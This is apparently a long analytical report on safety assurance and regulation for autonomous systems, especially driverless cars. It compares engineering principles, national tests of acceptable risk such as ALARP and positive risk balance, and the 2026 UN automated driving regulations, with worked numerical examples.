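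Software can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that nobody thought of. Principle 4 therefore requires developers to look for hazards that their own design decisions create, and a safety case fails it if they stopped looking once they had written the requirements. In 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings and the autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software returned to the first sensor, because a restart had erased the record of its fault. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and got back to Perth safely.

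The extra principle, 4+1, is that confidence in meeting the other four should match the software's contribution to risk. Nothing else can control a Boeing 777 if its primary flight computers fail, so Boeing used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computer that shuts down the reactor, so the computer's software needs less evidence than it would without the backup. A developer who offered the same modest evidence for a car's brakes as for its seat heaters would not meet this principle.

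All five principles have content, but the three standards that Hawkins and colleagues examined support them unevenly. Hawkins and colleagues admit that all three contain little about looking for hazards inside the software, and that the standards are better at tracing requirements than at preserving intent. They also drew on best practice, so principle 4 in particular is partly a view about what the standards ought to contain.

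The most disagreement is over how to apply Principle 4+1, that evidence should match the risk. The industrial standard, IEC 61508, ranks software by how much it has to reduce risk, an aviation standard puts more weight on how severe a failure would be, and ISO 26262 also considers whether the driver could keep control of the car. This last measure is hard to apply to a car without a driver. Two countries could agree on the principle and still demand very different amounts of evidence. The principles also do not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a matter for national tests.

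Hawkins and his colleagues wrote before machine learning was common in safety-critical machines. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, hold that the established methods of assuring software don't apply to machine learning, where training data replace much of the written specification. They propose a six-stage method that runs from the component's role in the system through its requirements, data, training and testing to its deployment. At each stage the developer adds a part of the safety case. In the second stage, developers translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component and show that the two are equivalent, which is very nearly principle 2. The York principles therefore seem to apply to machine learning even though some of the techniques engineers first used to satisfy them do not.

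### The RAIN principles for hazardous environments

The 4+1 principles apply to any safety-critical software. Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues' *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) covers autonomous machines in places with hazards such as radiation or toxic chemicals. This white paper came from a group connected with the RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry. Three of the six authors worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety authority. The paper was meant to supplement existing standards, and it is summarised in seven recommendations. For most of these, it is easy to imagine something that would not meet the recommendation.

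| Recommendation | Something that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Assure the hardware as well as the software | A robot whose cable insulation nobody has checked against the radiation on site |
| Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment | An assessment that overlooks how the robot's cameras could be used to watch workers |
| Combine mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, with the strongest methods for the most critical parts | A safety case that relies on simulation alone |
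| Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible | Hard to say, because a developer can always plead that more was impossible |
| Define tasks and missions clearly | A robot with no written account of how its task might go wrong |
| Check the system while it runs as well as beforehand | A robot arm with nothing to detect that it is moving too fast |
| Trace requirements through the design into the finished system | A finished robot in which nobody can find what became of a safety requirement |

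The detailed principles behind these recommendations are stricter. A learned component that interprets sensor data should not control the machine's movements directly. Its output should first pass through a "governor", a simpler component that engineers can analyse. A car in which a single neural network turned camera images straight into steering commands would violate this principle. Developers should also avoid systems that keep learning after deployment unless this is absolutely necessary, and should keep remote control as a backup. The radio or cable link then becomes part of the system and needs its own evidence of safety.

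One of the RAIN principles allows people near a robot only after its developers have shown that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. This requirement may be reasonable in a nuclear plant, where a wall can separate the robot from the workers, but it could not work on public roads, because no car, driverless or ordinary, meets it. The RAIN principles are more specific than York's about what a machine should be like, which is partly why fewer industries could adopt them.

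### The Warwick framework for land, air and sea

A project at WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, began with the regulators and companies who would have to use a common approach. Scattered conversations had suggested that people working on automated cars, aircraft and ships faced similar problems, so WMG brought together 100 people from different kinds of transport in March 2022. Three working parties then met between October 2022 and February 2023 to discuss simulation, a common framework for assurance, and how safe people believe automated transport is. They met at first mainly with regulators, and later with developers and potential users as well. About halfway through, members noticed that remotely operated vehicles raised many of the same problems, so WMG added a workshop on them.

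WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* appeared in March 2023, after ten meetings and over 200 person-days of discussion. It divides assurance into three kinds.

- Performance assurance covers how the machine behaves. Developers collect scenarios, run them in simulation, on test tracks or on real routes, and argue from the results that the system is safe. This continues after deployment, because updates and worn parts can change the machine.
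- Process assurance covers how the developer works. Nobody can run the billions of scenarios a vehicle might meet, so auditors examine how the company sets requirements, tests against them and monitors the system in service.
- Usage assurance covers whether the people involved, including those at the regulator, are competent to carry out these processes. WMG notes that no benchmark qualification exists for auditing automated systems.

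The framework also separates two safety cases. The system safety case is the argument that the machine is safe within its ODD, and it stays the same wherever the machine is deployed unless someone modifies the machine. The operational safety case is the argument that the machine is safe in a particular place, so it has to change for each deployment. This division is attractive for a vehicle sold in several countries, since one authority might reuse the system safety case and concentrate on the operational one.

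WMG recommended shared definitions, a way of qualifying simulators, coordination between government programmes, and a common framework built on the operational design domain (ODD). It also recommended common principles for explaining safety to different audiences, and a more active role for independent organisations in doing so, because people distrust safety claims from anyone who stands to gain from them.

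The recommendation on simulators is the most detailed. Under WMG's scheme, developers drive the real vehicle and a virtual one along the same path and compare what the real and simulated sensors detect. Auditors then check how the developer built the simulator and whether its users are competent. A simulator that fails any of these checks doesn't qualify, however realistic it looks. Low-fidelity simulation can still be useful, though. In one study cited by Luckcuck and colleagues, it reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

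Other parts of the framework would be much easier to satisfy. WMG lists the method for defining "safe enough" as common to land, air and sea, but the safety thresholds as different for each. A ship regulator and a drone regulator could both adopt the method and still disagree in every case about what is safe enough.

Most of the 38 organisations that contributed to the working parties were British, including the country's civil aviation, maritime and vehicle-approval authorities. The framework is therefore better evidence of agreement between industries within Britain than of agreement between countries.

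### One principle in a car, a ship and an infusion pump

York's principle 2, preserving the intent of a requirement, can be tried on three very different machines.

Paterson and colleagues use a car's road-sign detector as their worked example. The car is meant to obey the signs that apply to it, and an engineer might turn this into a required accuracy in recognising signs. But some motorway signs apply only to vehicles leaving at the next junction. If the detector recognises such a sign but misjudges its position, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway, and a high recognition score would not reveal this problem.

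An automated ship has to avoid collisions, as the international rules of the sea already require of human crews. Suppose its engineers specify a minimum distance of half a nautical mile from any other vessel. This works in open water, but the ship also has to dock, and WMG points out that it will meet different situations in Tokyo, Singapore and Plymouth. It could not keep half a mile from every other vessel in a busy port. If the engineers switch the requirement off at low speed, the ship could head straight for a rowing boat at that speed and still meet its specification.

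For an infusion pump, the intent is that the patient receives the dose the nurse chose. Suppose the detailed requirement is for the pump to refuse any rate above 500 millilitres an hour. If the nurse enters 10 and key bounce registers the zero twice, the pump accepts a rate of 100. The software has again met its specification, but the pump delivers the drug at ten times the rate the nurse chose.

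Assessors of all three machines can ask the developer in what conditions the machine could meet this requirement and still hurt someone, but the answers and the evidence have little in common. A pump maker can test every key, whereas Paterson and colleagues say that nobody could assemble a complete set of the scenes a road-sign detector might encounter. A car regulator would therefore learn something from a pump regulator about what to ask, but much more from another car regulator.

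### Agreement in words only

The most common criticism of shared principles is that people agree on the words but mean different things by them. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, which compared 84 guidelines on AI ethics and found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But no principle appeared in all 84, and guidelines that used the same word differed over what it meant, why it mattered, who had to follow it and how to put it into practice.

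The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that medicine can work with broad principles because doctors have a common aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. He said AI developers had none of these to the same degree, and that terms such as fairness hid political disagreements that no list of principles would resolve.

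This criticism applies less to safety principles than to ethical ones. Everyone agrees that a pedestrian's death is a harm, and accident investigators can often establish which requirement was missing. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also have much of what Mittelstadt found in medicine, but car software has less of it, and driving software built with machine learning has even less.

Even the word "safety" can cause confusion. Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Roughly, safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, and security means protecting the system from someone or something in its surroundings. Safety engineers analyse faults and hazards, while security engineers model attackers.

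Zhao gives the example of a safety case for a driverless car, which claims that the developer has dealt with every hazardous scenario identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how readily the car detects objects. This is a security threat, but it invalidates the safety claim. If the review documents call both safety and security problems *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete and not request evidence about attackers or the update system. Zhao proposes using *anquan* for safety and *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security, without changing the official names of laws and standards.

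Zhao's example is hypothetical, and he doesn't report a real review that went wrong this way. He also says that Chinese researchers know the difference well, and China has separate standards for functional safety and cybersecurity. So the ambiguity probably makes an oversight more likely, but not inevitable. A British or American authority reading a Chinese safety case could guard against this by asking which kind of *anquan* each claim concerns.

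The same approach works for other agreements on wording. Two authorities that think they share a principle can each assess the same few safety cases, including some bad ones, and compare which they reject. If they reject different ones, they at least know what they disagree about before a real product depends on their agreement.

### Who makes the hard choices

Even when inspectors understand a principle in the same way, it leaves them a lot to decide. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) argued that the usual case for rules, that they make law certain and predictable, is often overstated, and he focused instead on how rules allocate power. A legislature that sets a limit of 70 mph decides how fast people may drive, but if it only tells them to drive prudently, it leaves that decision to the police and the courts. Under a shared safety principle, the decision would pass to the granting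 authority, and often in practice to the developer who writes the safety case, neither of which the receiving country's public chose.

Principles-based regulation was fashionable in finance until the financial crisis badly damaged its reputation, as Black recounts in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010). The crisis suggests that a regulator needs the means and the will to challenge a firm's own reading of a principle. It doesn't show that regulators should have preferred detailed rules, which Black says did little better.

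Braithwaite's answer was to combine binding principles with non-binding rules. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) suggests that aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA requires makers of engine controls to minimise software errors using a method it has approved, suited to how critical the software is. It also publishes or recognises guidance that describes one acceptable way to comply. Companies can follow this guidance to be sure their approach is acceptable, or propose a better one. WMG's working parties widely agreed that automated transport urgently needs guidance of this kind because formal standards take so long to write.

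Guidance also makes it easier for countries to compare how they interpret a principle, since much of their disagreement will show up in the guidance. It doesn't remove the discretion that worried Schauer, but prescriptive rules can't remove it either when nobody knows how to write them, as with much of the behaviour of a learned driving system. The developer then makes the hard choices with less supervision. Reliance gives some protection, because the receiving authority can still refuse.

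### Regulating autonomy inside each sector

Borson and the aerospace engineer Xu, of the University of Maryland, doubt that common principles should be about autonomy. They argue that governments will regulate driverless cars as cars and diagnostic AI as a medical device because law is path dependent, meaning that earlier choices make it hard to change course even when a different arrangement would be better. Officials already have staff, procedures and legal powers suited to the old products, and adapting these is easier than starting again.

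To show what this does to a principle, they follow one through American law. The principle is that an autonomous system should fail safely.

- For aircraft, they expect the FAA to set a performance requirement and check it before certifying the design. It had already proposed that larger drones should carry out a predetermined action automatically if they lose contact with the operator.
- For cars, the federal government might require particular equipment, such as two types of sensor, or might restrict automated driving to certain conditions. The maker would certify its own compliance.
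- California requires manufacturers to describe how a car will react when it leaves its ODD.
- Courts might find a maker negligent if its software failed to notice that a driver had stopped paying attention.

One principle could therefore produce at least four kinds of obligation, written by different people and enforced in different ways, so an engineer who knew only the principle would have little idea what to build.

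Borson and Xu present their argument as informed prediction, and a good part of it has proved correct since 2022. NHTSA dealt with Zoox through exemptions from its existing vehicle standards, and the European Union fitted driverless cars into its existing type-approval system. Borson and Xu also recognise that path dependence has drawbacks. Regulators may force old requirements, such as a human operator, onto machines they don't suit, and closed professional cultures can exclude the software engineers they now need. A technology with no real predecessor may have no suitable framework to inherit.

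Their argument is a stronger objection to a common framework for land, air and sea than to sharing principles between countries. They accept that some principles apply to autonomous systems in general, and insist only that each sector has to translate them into its own law. Two countries that regulate the same kind of machine have much less to translate, at least if their regulatory systems are alike. Borson and Xu find that American and European aviation regulation are similar in structure. In medical devices, the FDA reviews the riskier products itself, while European countries designate outside bodies to assess them, and Europe has no public database of approval documents for a foreign regulator to consult. For cars, some countries let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while others require type approval. If sharing principles is easiest where institutions already match, aviation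 is a better place to begin than cars.

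## How safe is safe enough: national tests of acceptable risk

To apply the principle that an autonomous system must be acceptably safe, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. Six tests are in use or under discussion for driverless cars. In the table, R stands for risk, usually measured as expected deaths per hour of operation or, for a single person, as the chance of death per year.

| Test | Where it comes from | Decision rule |
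|---|---|---|
| Globally at least equivalent | French railways | Accept if total R of the new system ≤ total R of a comparable existing one |
| Positive risk balance | German ethics commission | Accept if total R with the system < total R with human drivers |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | German railways | Accept if R for any one person ≤ 1 in 100,000 a year |
| As low as reasonably practicable | British workplace law | Add each safety measure unless its cost > d × its benefit, where d is greater than 1 |
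| Absence of unreasonable risk | International car standards | Accept if no unreasonable risk remains (in EU law, if R ≤ R of a manually driven vehicle) |
| Competent and careful driver | British traffic law | Accept if the system drives at least as well as such a driver would |

### Comparing a new machine with what it replaces

Under the French test, *globalement au moins équivalent*, a new metro or tram may enter service if its overall risk is no higher than that of an existing system doing a similar job. French law has applied the same idea to automated road transport since 2021. *Globalement* means that only total risk counts, so a driverless shuttle that injures more standing passengers by braking sharply can still pass if it hits fewer cyclists.

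The result depends heavily on which existing system the developer picks for comparison. A driverless vehicle with eight seats could count as a small bus or a large taxi, and bus passengers have a much lower death rate per mile than car passengers. The standard also tightens over time, because each approved robotaxi becomes an existing system that the next one has to match.

Positive risk balance is similar, but it always compares the machine with human drivers and requires the machine to be safer. A commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded in 2017 that the state could justify licensing automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human drivers do. It accepted that some technically unavoidable risk would remain. To calculate the balance, analysts multiply the frequency of each outcome by a weight for its severity and add up the results. A system that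 causes fewer deaths but more broken legs than human drivers could therefore pass or fail depending on the weight they give a broken leg.

### A fixed limit and a cost test

Minimum endogenous mortality bases the risk limit for a new technical system on the lowest death rate of any age group, rather than on the safety of older machines. The railway engineers who devised it put that rate, found between ages 5 and 15, at 2 in 10,000 a year. They assumed that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so they allowed a new one to add at most a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Death rates at that age have since fallen by about half in western Europe, so the same reasoning would now produce a stricter limit. It's odd for a train's permitted risk to depend on child mortality, but two countries can both apply a fixed number without arguing about whose drivers to use as the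 benchmark.

The British test, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), goes back to a 1949 court case about a fatal roof fall in a coal mine. An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, adds outer limits. It generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, but it did not write these limits for road traffic.

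Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each running 3,000 hours a year, causes a total of 0.6 deaths a year. An extra sensor would halve that, preventing 0.3 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £600,000 a year. With an illustrative disproportion factor d of 3, the operator must fit the sensor if it costs up to £1.8 million a year, or £1,800 per car.

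The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at over $13 million, or around £10 million. At that value the benefit is £3 million, which would justify spending £3,000 per car without any disproportion factor. Two countries could therefore both adopt ALARP and disagree about whether a £2,500 sensor is required. It is also hard for one authority to reuse another's ALARP verdict, because a crash rate alone can't show that a system meets the test. The answer also depends on what else the developer could have done and what it would have cost at the time.

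### Unreasonable risk in EU Regulation 2022/1426

Car engineers usually aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, but it doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable. When the Department for Transport asked for evidence on British safety principles in 2025, some respondents found the phrase too vague to apply. They also thought it might conflict with the British Automated Vehicles Act, which uses "acceptably safe".

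For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk more precisely, as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users together that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is very close to the French test. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, where this information is available.

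A footnote to that requirement contains the EU's only overall figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and offers it as an indicative criterion that makers "could" consider. Makers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules with effect from 24 March 2026 but left the figure and the definition unchanged.

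The Commission's research centre later described the figure as merely one example in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). Ciuffo and colleagues say makers may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, and suggest comparing robotaxis with taxis and automated shuttles with buses. They also acknowledge that aggregate accident data do not separate competent and careful drivers from everyone else, so a maker may need a stricter threshold.

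A maker can compare a system with any such threshold by estimating its remaining risk scenario by scenario. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100 hours, the system crashes in one of every 100,000 such cases, and one crash in 100 kills somebody. Multiplying these rates gives 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or 1% of the indicative figure. The maker repeats this for other scenarios and combines the results, although Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simple addition can mislead when the dangerous conditions are rare.

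In its comments on the draft EU rules, ETSC asked for a firmer test that used recent accident data from the area and service concerned and set criteria above the current level of safety. It feared that old national averages for whole classes of vehicle would make poor benchmarks for systems such as automated parking.

In particular situations the EU rules are already much more demanding than the general definition. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

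v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time taken to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. Elsewhere the regulation assumes that human drivers with right of way take 1.5 seconds to react, and putting that into the formula gives just over 3 seconds. An alert human can do better than 1.5 seconds, but nobody starts braking in a tenth of a second.

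The 2026 amendment goes further for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The system must avoid every collision with anything in its path. European law therefore requires automated vehicles to be as safe as human drivers overall, to react better than a human when a car cuts in, and to avoid all such collisions in a car park. An authority outside the EU would learn more about an EU-approved vehicle's safety from its results in these scenarios than from the phrase "free of unreasonable risk".

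### Britain's competent and careful driver

The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of such a driver. Courts apply that standard to a particular piece of driving after the event and never have to translate it into a crash rate. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made it a requirement for authorising automated vehicles. The government must write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be (a positive risk balance).

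In its June 2026 consultation on the draft statement, the Department for Transport went over several options. Three came from the Law Commissions' earlier review:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver.

The department also considered a standard above careful and competent, and numerical targets such as matching the safest given percentage of human drivers. It proposed careful and competent as the minimum, partly because nobody had defined the higher standard, and many of the behaviours respondents associated with it also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. It objected to numerical targets because collision figures arrive too late to help at authorisation, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable.

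Critics said the proposed standard was unambitious for a machine that doesn't get tired or drunk. Some pointed out that the public holds railways and airlines to much stricter standards than drivers. The department replied that a careful and competent driver is already better than average, because the average includes people who are distracted or impaired, and that a higher standard would delay the benefits. The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, because a stricter standard leads to more deaths only if it excludes systems that would have met the lower one, and nobody knows yet how many systems fall between the two.

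The department did not define "careful and competent" in numbers, and doing so may not be possible. Participants in six public workshops it commissioned often found the phrase ambiguous, and they described good driving through behaviour rather than statistics. The draft also describes good driving through behaviour, and its ten principles cover obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, responding to hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, driving predictably, improving safety for all, interacting safely with other road users and with emergency services, staying within design limits and suiting the territory. Britain's driving-test agency and vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework for assessing driving examiners so that officials can apply it to automated vehicles.

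A vehicle can pass a test based on crash rates and fail one based on behaviour, or the reverse. A robotaxi might avoid ninety-nine crashes that careful drivers would have had, then drive slowly into a parked fire engine that a careful driver would have seen. Its risk balance would be excellent, but its driving would have fallen below that standard. Another car might drive well whenever it is examined but have a rare fault that examiners never see. The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers, and it plans to check this through annual monitoring. British officials will therefore judge behaviour at authorisation and outcomes only later.

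The second aim of the Act is harder to check than the first, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the vehicles. If robotaxis attract people who used to take the train, road deaths could rise even if every robotaxi drives better than the average human.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Salisbury reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) that the Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and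 two days later Salisbury still described the statement as a draft. The proposed standard, which the UN's draft rules also use, therefore isn't final.

### One driving system, two countries

Suppose a driverless system causes 2 deaths in every 10 million hours of operation. National statistics usually count deaths per mile, so comparing the two requires an average speed to convert hours to miles. At 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles.

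- **United States.** NHTSA's figure for 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Over 300 million miles that makes 3.6 deaths.
- **Great Britain.** The Department for Transport recorded 1,602 road deaths in 2024, or about 0.48 per 100 million vehicle miles. Over 300 million miles that makes 1.4 deaths.

The system is 44% safer than the average American driver and causes about 40% more deaths than the average British one. Small changes in the national figures would not matter, because the system's own rate at 30 mph is 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles, well away from both. (NHTSA's early estimates for 2025 put the American rate nearer 1.1.)

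The minimum endogenous mortality test limits a person's risk of death per year, so applying it requires an assumption about yearly exposure. Suppose a passenger rides alone for 300 hours a year, a little under an hour a day, and for simplicity bears all the risk. The passenger's chance of death is then 300 × 2 / 10,000,000, or 6 in 100,000 a year, which is six times the limit. Even if half the people killed were outside the car, the passenger's risk would be three times the limit.

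| Benchmark | Deaths allowed in 10 million hours | Verdict on a system causing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | 3.6 | Passes |
| Average British driver | 1.4 | Fails |
| EU indicative figure | 1 | Fails, unless the maker justifies another measure |
| Minimum endogenous mortality, 300 hours a year | 0.33 | Fails |
| Competent and careful driver | Unknown, but below the average driver | Fails in Britain, uncertain in the United States |
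| ALARP | None | Depends on what further improvements would cost |

In the United States, the system would fail the careful-driver test if careful drivers were more than 44% safer than average. They may well be, since drunk drivers alone are involved in about 30% of American road deaths.

The numerical benchmarks in the table differ by a factor of about eleven. Outside that range, the agreement on "acceptably safe" still settles whether a system passes, because a system causing 5 deaths in 10 million hours would fail every numerical benchmark and one causing 0.2 would pass them all. Inside the range, one authority can reject a system that another accepts, even though both have applied their benchmarks correctly.

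The table also suggests that some of the benchmarks are stricter than their descriptions imply. The average British driver fails the EU's indicative figure at 30 mph, although British roads are among the safest in Europe. Ordinary driving also fails Germany's minimum endogenous mortality test, and that comparison needs no assumption about speed. The test limits deaths from one technical system to 10 per million people each year, while road traffic kills about 24 per million in Great Britain and about 115 per million in the United States.

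The conversion leaves out a good deal, and average speed matters most. The American and British tests give different results only at average speeds between about 17 and 42 mph. In a congested city centre at 12 mph, 10 million hours of driving covers 120 million miles. The average American driver would cause 1.4 deaths over that distance, so the system would fail in both countries.

National averages also include motorways, motorcycles, lorries and old cars, which a robotaxi's record may not. They divide deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so when a crash between two cars kills one person, that death is counted once against the mileage of both cars. If the maker counts every death in a crash involving its vehicle, whoever caused it, its system looks worse by comparison. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research company TRL, warns against comparing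 automated and conventional rates without adjusting for each operation's exposure to risk. The example also treats the system's rate as known exactly, but knowing it exactly would require an enormous mileage.

The system's rate would probably also differ between the two countries. If a British authority rejected the system because of its record in Arizona, it would be comparing a car on American roads with drivers on British roads. Britain's tenth draft principle is meant to prevent that kind of comparison.

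### Who bears the remaining risk

A new system can reduce total deaths while raising the risk for some people. About a fifth of those killed on American roads are pedestrians or cyclists, so the average driver's 3.6 deaths might consist of 2.8 people in or on motor vehicles and 0.8 on foot or on a bicycle. Suppose a new system is excellent at avoiding other vehicles but poor at detecting people in the dark, and causes 0.9 deaths in the first group and 1.1 in the second. The total falls to 2, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise by almost 40%.

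This system would pass both the French test and positive risk balance, since they compare totals. It would also pass under the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, which combines the risk to occupants and other road users. A separate EU rule forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than that of people inside, but this seems to apply to the system's choices in an emergency, not to failures to detect a pedestrian. The EU's specific tests would be more likely to catch the problem, because they require the system, when driving at up to 60 km/h, to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at walking pace.

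Britain's draft deals with the issue more directly, but its wording is weaker than the government's stated intention. In the consultation, the Department for Transport says better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. Under the sixth draft principle, vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A maker could argue that a small increase in risk to cyclists was proportionate to a large improvement for everyone else, and the draft does not explain how to judge what is proportionate.

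It is reasonable to argue for accepting such trades, because refusing them could mean more deaths in total. But the pedestrians, unlike the passengers, did not choose the vehicle and do not benefit from the journey. This objection is stronger when the maker could fix the problem, for instance with a better night camera. ALARP handles that case better than tests that compare totals, because it requires the camera unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, even if the car is already safer overall than human drivers.

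Makers can at least publish separate figures for each group. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Figures for a broad group can still hide the risk to a smaller group within it. The British draft names disabled people among those most at risk, but the 80 responses to the department's 2025 call for evidence included none from a disability organisation. An authority considering a foreign approval could ask for these breakdowns, although for years each group will have so few deaths that only a very large difference would show.

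## The 2026 UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which administers both UN vehicle agreements, voted for two regulations on automated driving with almost the same technical text. No one has yet taken shared principles for autonomous systems further into law. Each regulation requires a vehicle that drives itself to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither sets a numerical threshold for this, but both describe in detail the evidence a manufacturer must produce.

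### From a framework document to a vote

The forum created a working party on automated vehicles in 2018, and a 2019 framework document set out common principles and divided up the work. Two groups of experts then worked separately on what an automated vehicle should be able to do and how to check that it can. Their work led to guidelines in 2024. A single drafting group, with co-chairs from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, began turning these into legal requirements. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists the table this group used that July to translate the recommendations into draft provisions.

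The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in two years, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Meanwhile, other experts searched the forum's existing regulations for requirements that assume a human driver, and proposed 93 amendments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* explains that these amendments keep the old regulations applicable to vehicles without conventional controls. Applying American standards to such vehicles has been a problem for Zoox.

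The working party approved both drafts in January 2026, with square brackets still marking some unsettled wording. In May the experts noticed that the drafting group had left out the content of a paper they had already approved, and they corrected the texts a month before the vote. Twelve members, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, voted for the global version. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

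### A robotaxi goes through the process

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless robotaxi in Rotterdam at up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in thick fog. It plans to apply to the Dutch vehicle authority once the new rules allow it. Much of what follows comes from paragraph-by-paragraph comments on the draft rules by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main American car industry lobby. The drafters changed mostly details after those comments were made in February.

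The company needs a safety management system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, says that independent auditors from inside and outside the company must examine it periodically. The system must also cover suppliers. If another firm makes the robotaxi's laser sensors, for example, the company must manage the safety requirements it passes to that firm. The Alliance objects that carmakers often lack information about firms beyond their direct suppliers, who may also be outside the authority's jurisdiction.

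Under draft guidance, the assessor checks the company's safety policy for things such as evidence of commitment to safety and ways of involving staff in a safety culture. A July 2026 proposal, in the papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the assessor focus on whether training plans exist and are maintained. Under the earlier wording, the company was expected to develop competence actively through structured training. The new version is easier to audit, but the existence of a training plan is weak evidence that staff have learned what they need.

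**Simulation.** The robotaxi will not encounter enough fog, trams and swerving cyclists on real roads, so the company will simulate many of its test scenarios. It must show that the simulation is credible. A June amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also requires it to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify their limitations. If the simulator models rain but not fog, the company must state this in its file, and an assessor can then reject any claim about fog based on that simulator.

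The rules even cover the qualifications of individual people who work on the simulation. The Alliance calls this extremely prescriptive and inconsistent with the drafters' promise to regulate performance. Its point about consistency is reasonable, but WMG's scheme for qualifying simulators also checks whether users are competent. This is sensible because an assessor can't rerun every scenario, so confidence in the results depends partly on who produced them.

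The company must also test on a track and on public roads. In May, SAE International, the engineers' association, proposed a clarification that would require a root-cause analysis if the robotaxi hits something during these tests. If the driving system had contributed, the company would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal).

**The safety case.** In its safety case, the company makes the top-level claim that the robotaxi is free from unreasonable risk. It supports this claim by describing the vehicle, its ODD and how it responds to failures, for instance by switching to a backup or withdrawing a function. One branch of the safety case will presumably argue that the car recognises thickening fog and stops in time.

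An independent reviewer must examine the safety case, but the Alliance found that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants manufacturers to be free to use staff from a separate part of their own organisation. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a documentation exercise, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. An internal reviewer can understand the system better than an outsider, but the Dutch authority would be unwise to count an internal review as a second opinion.

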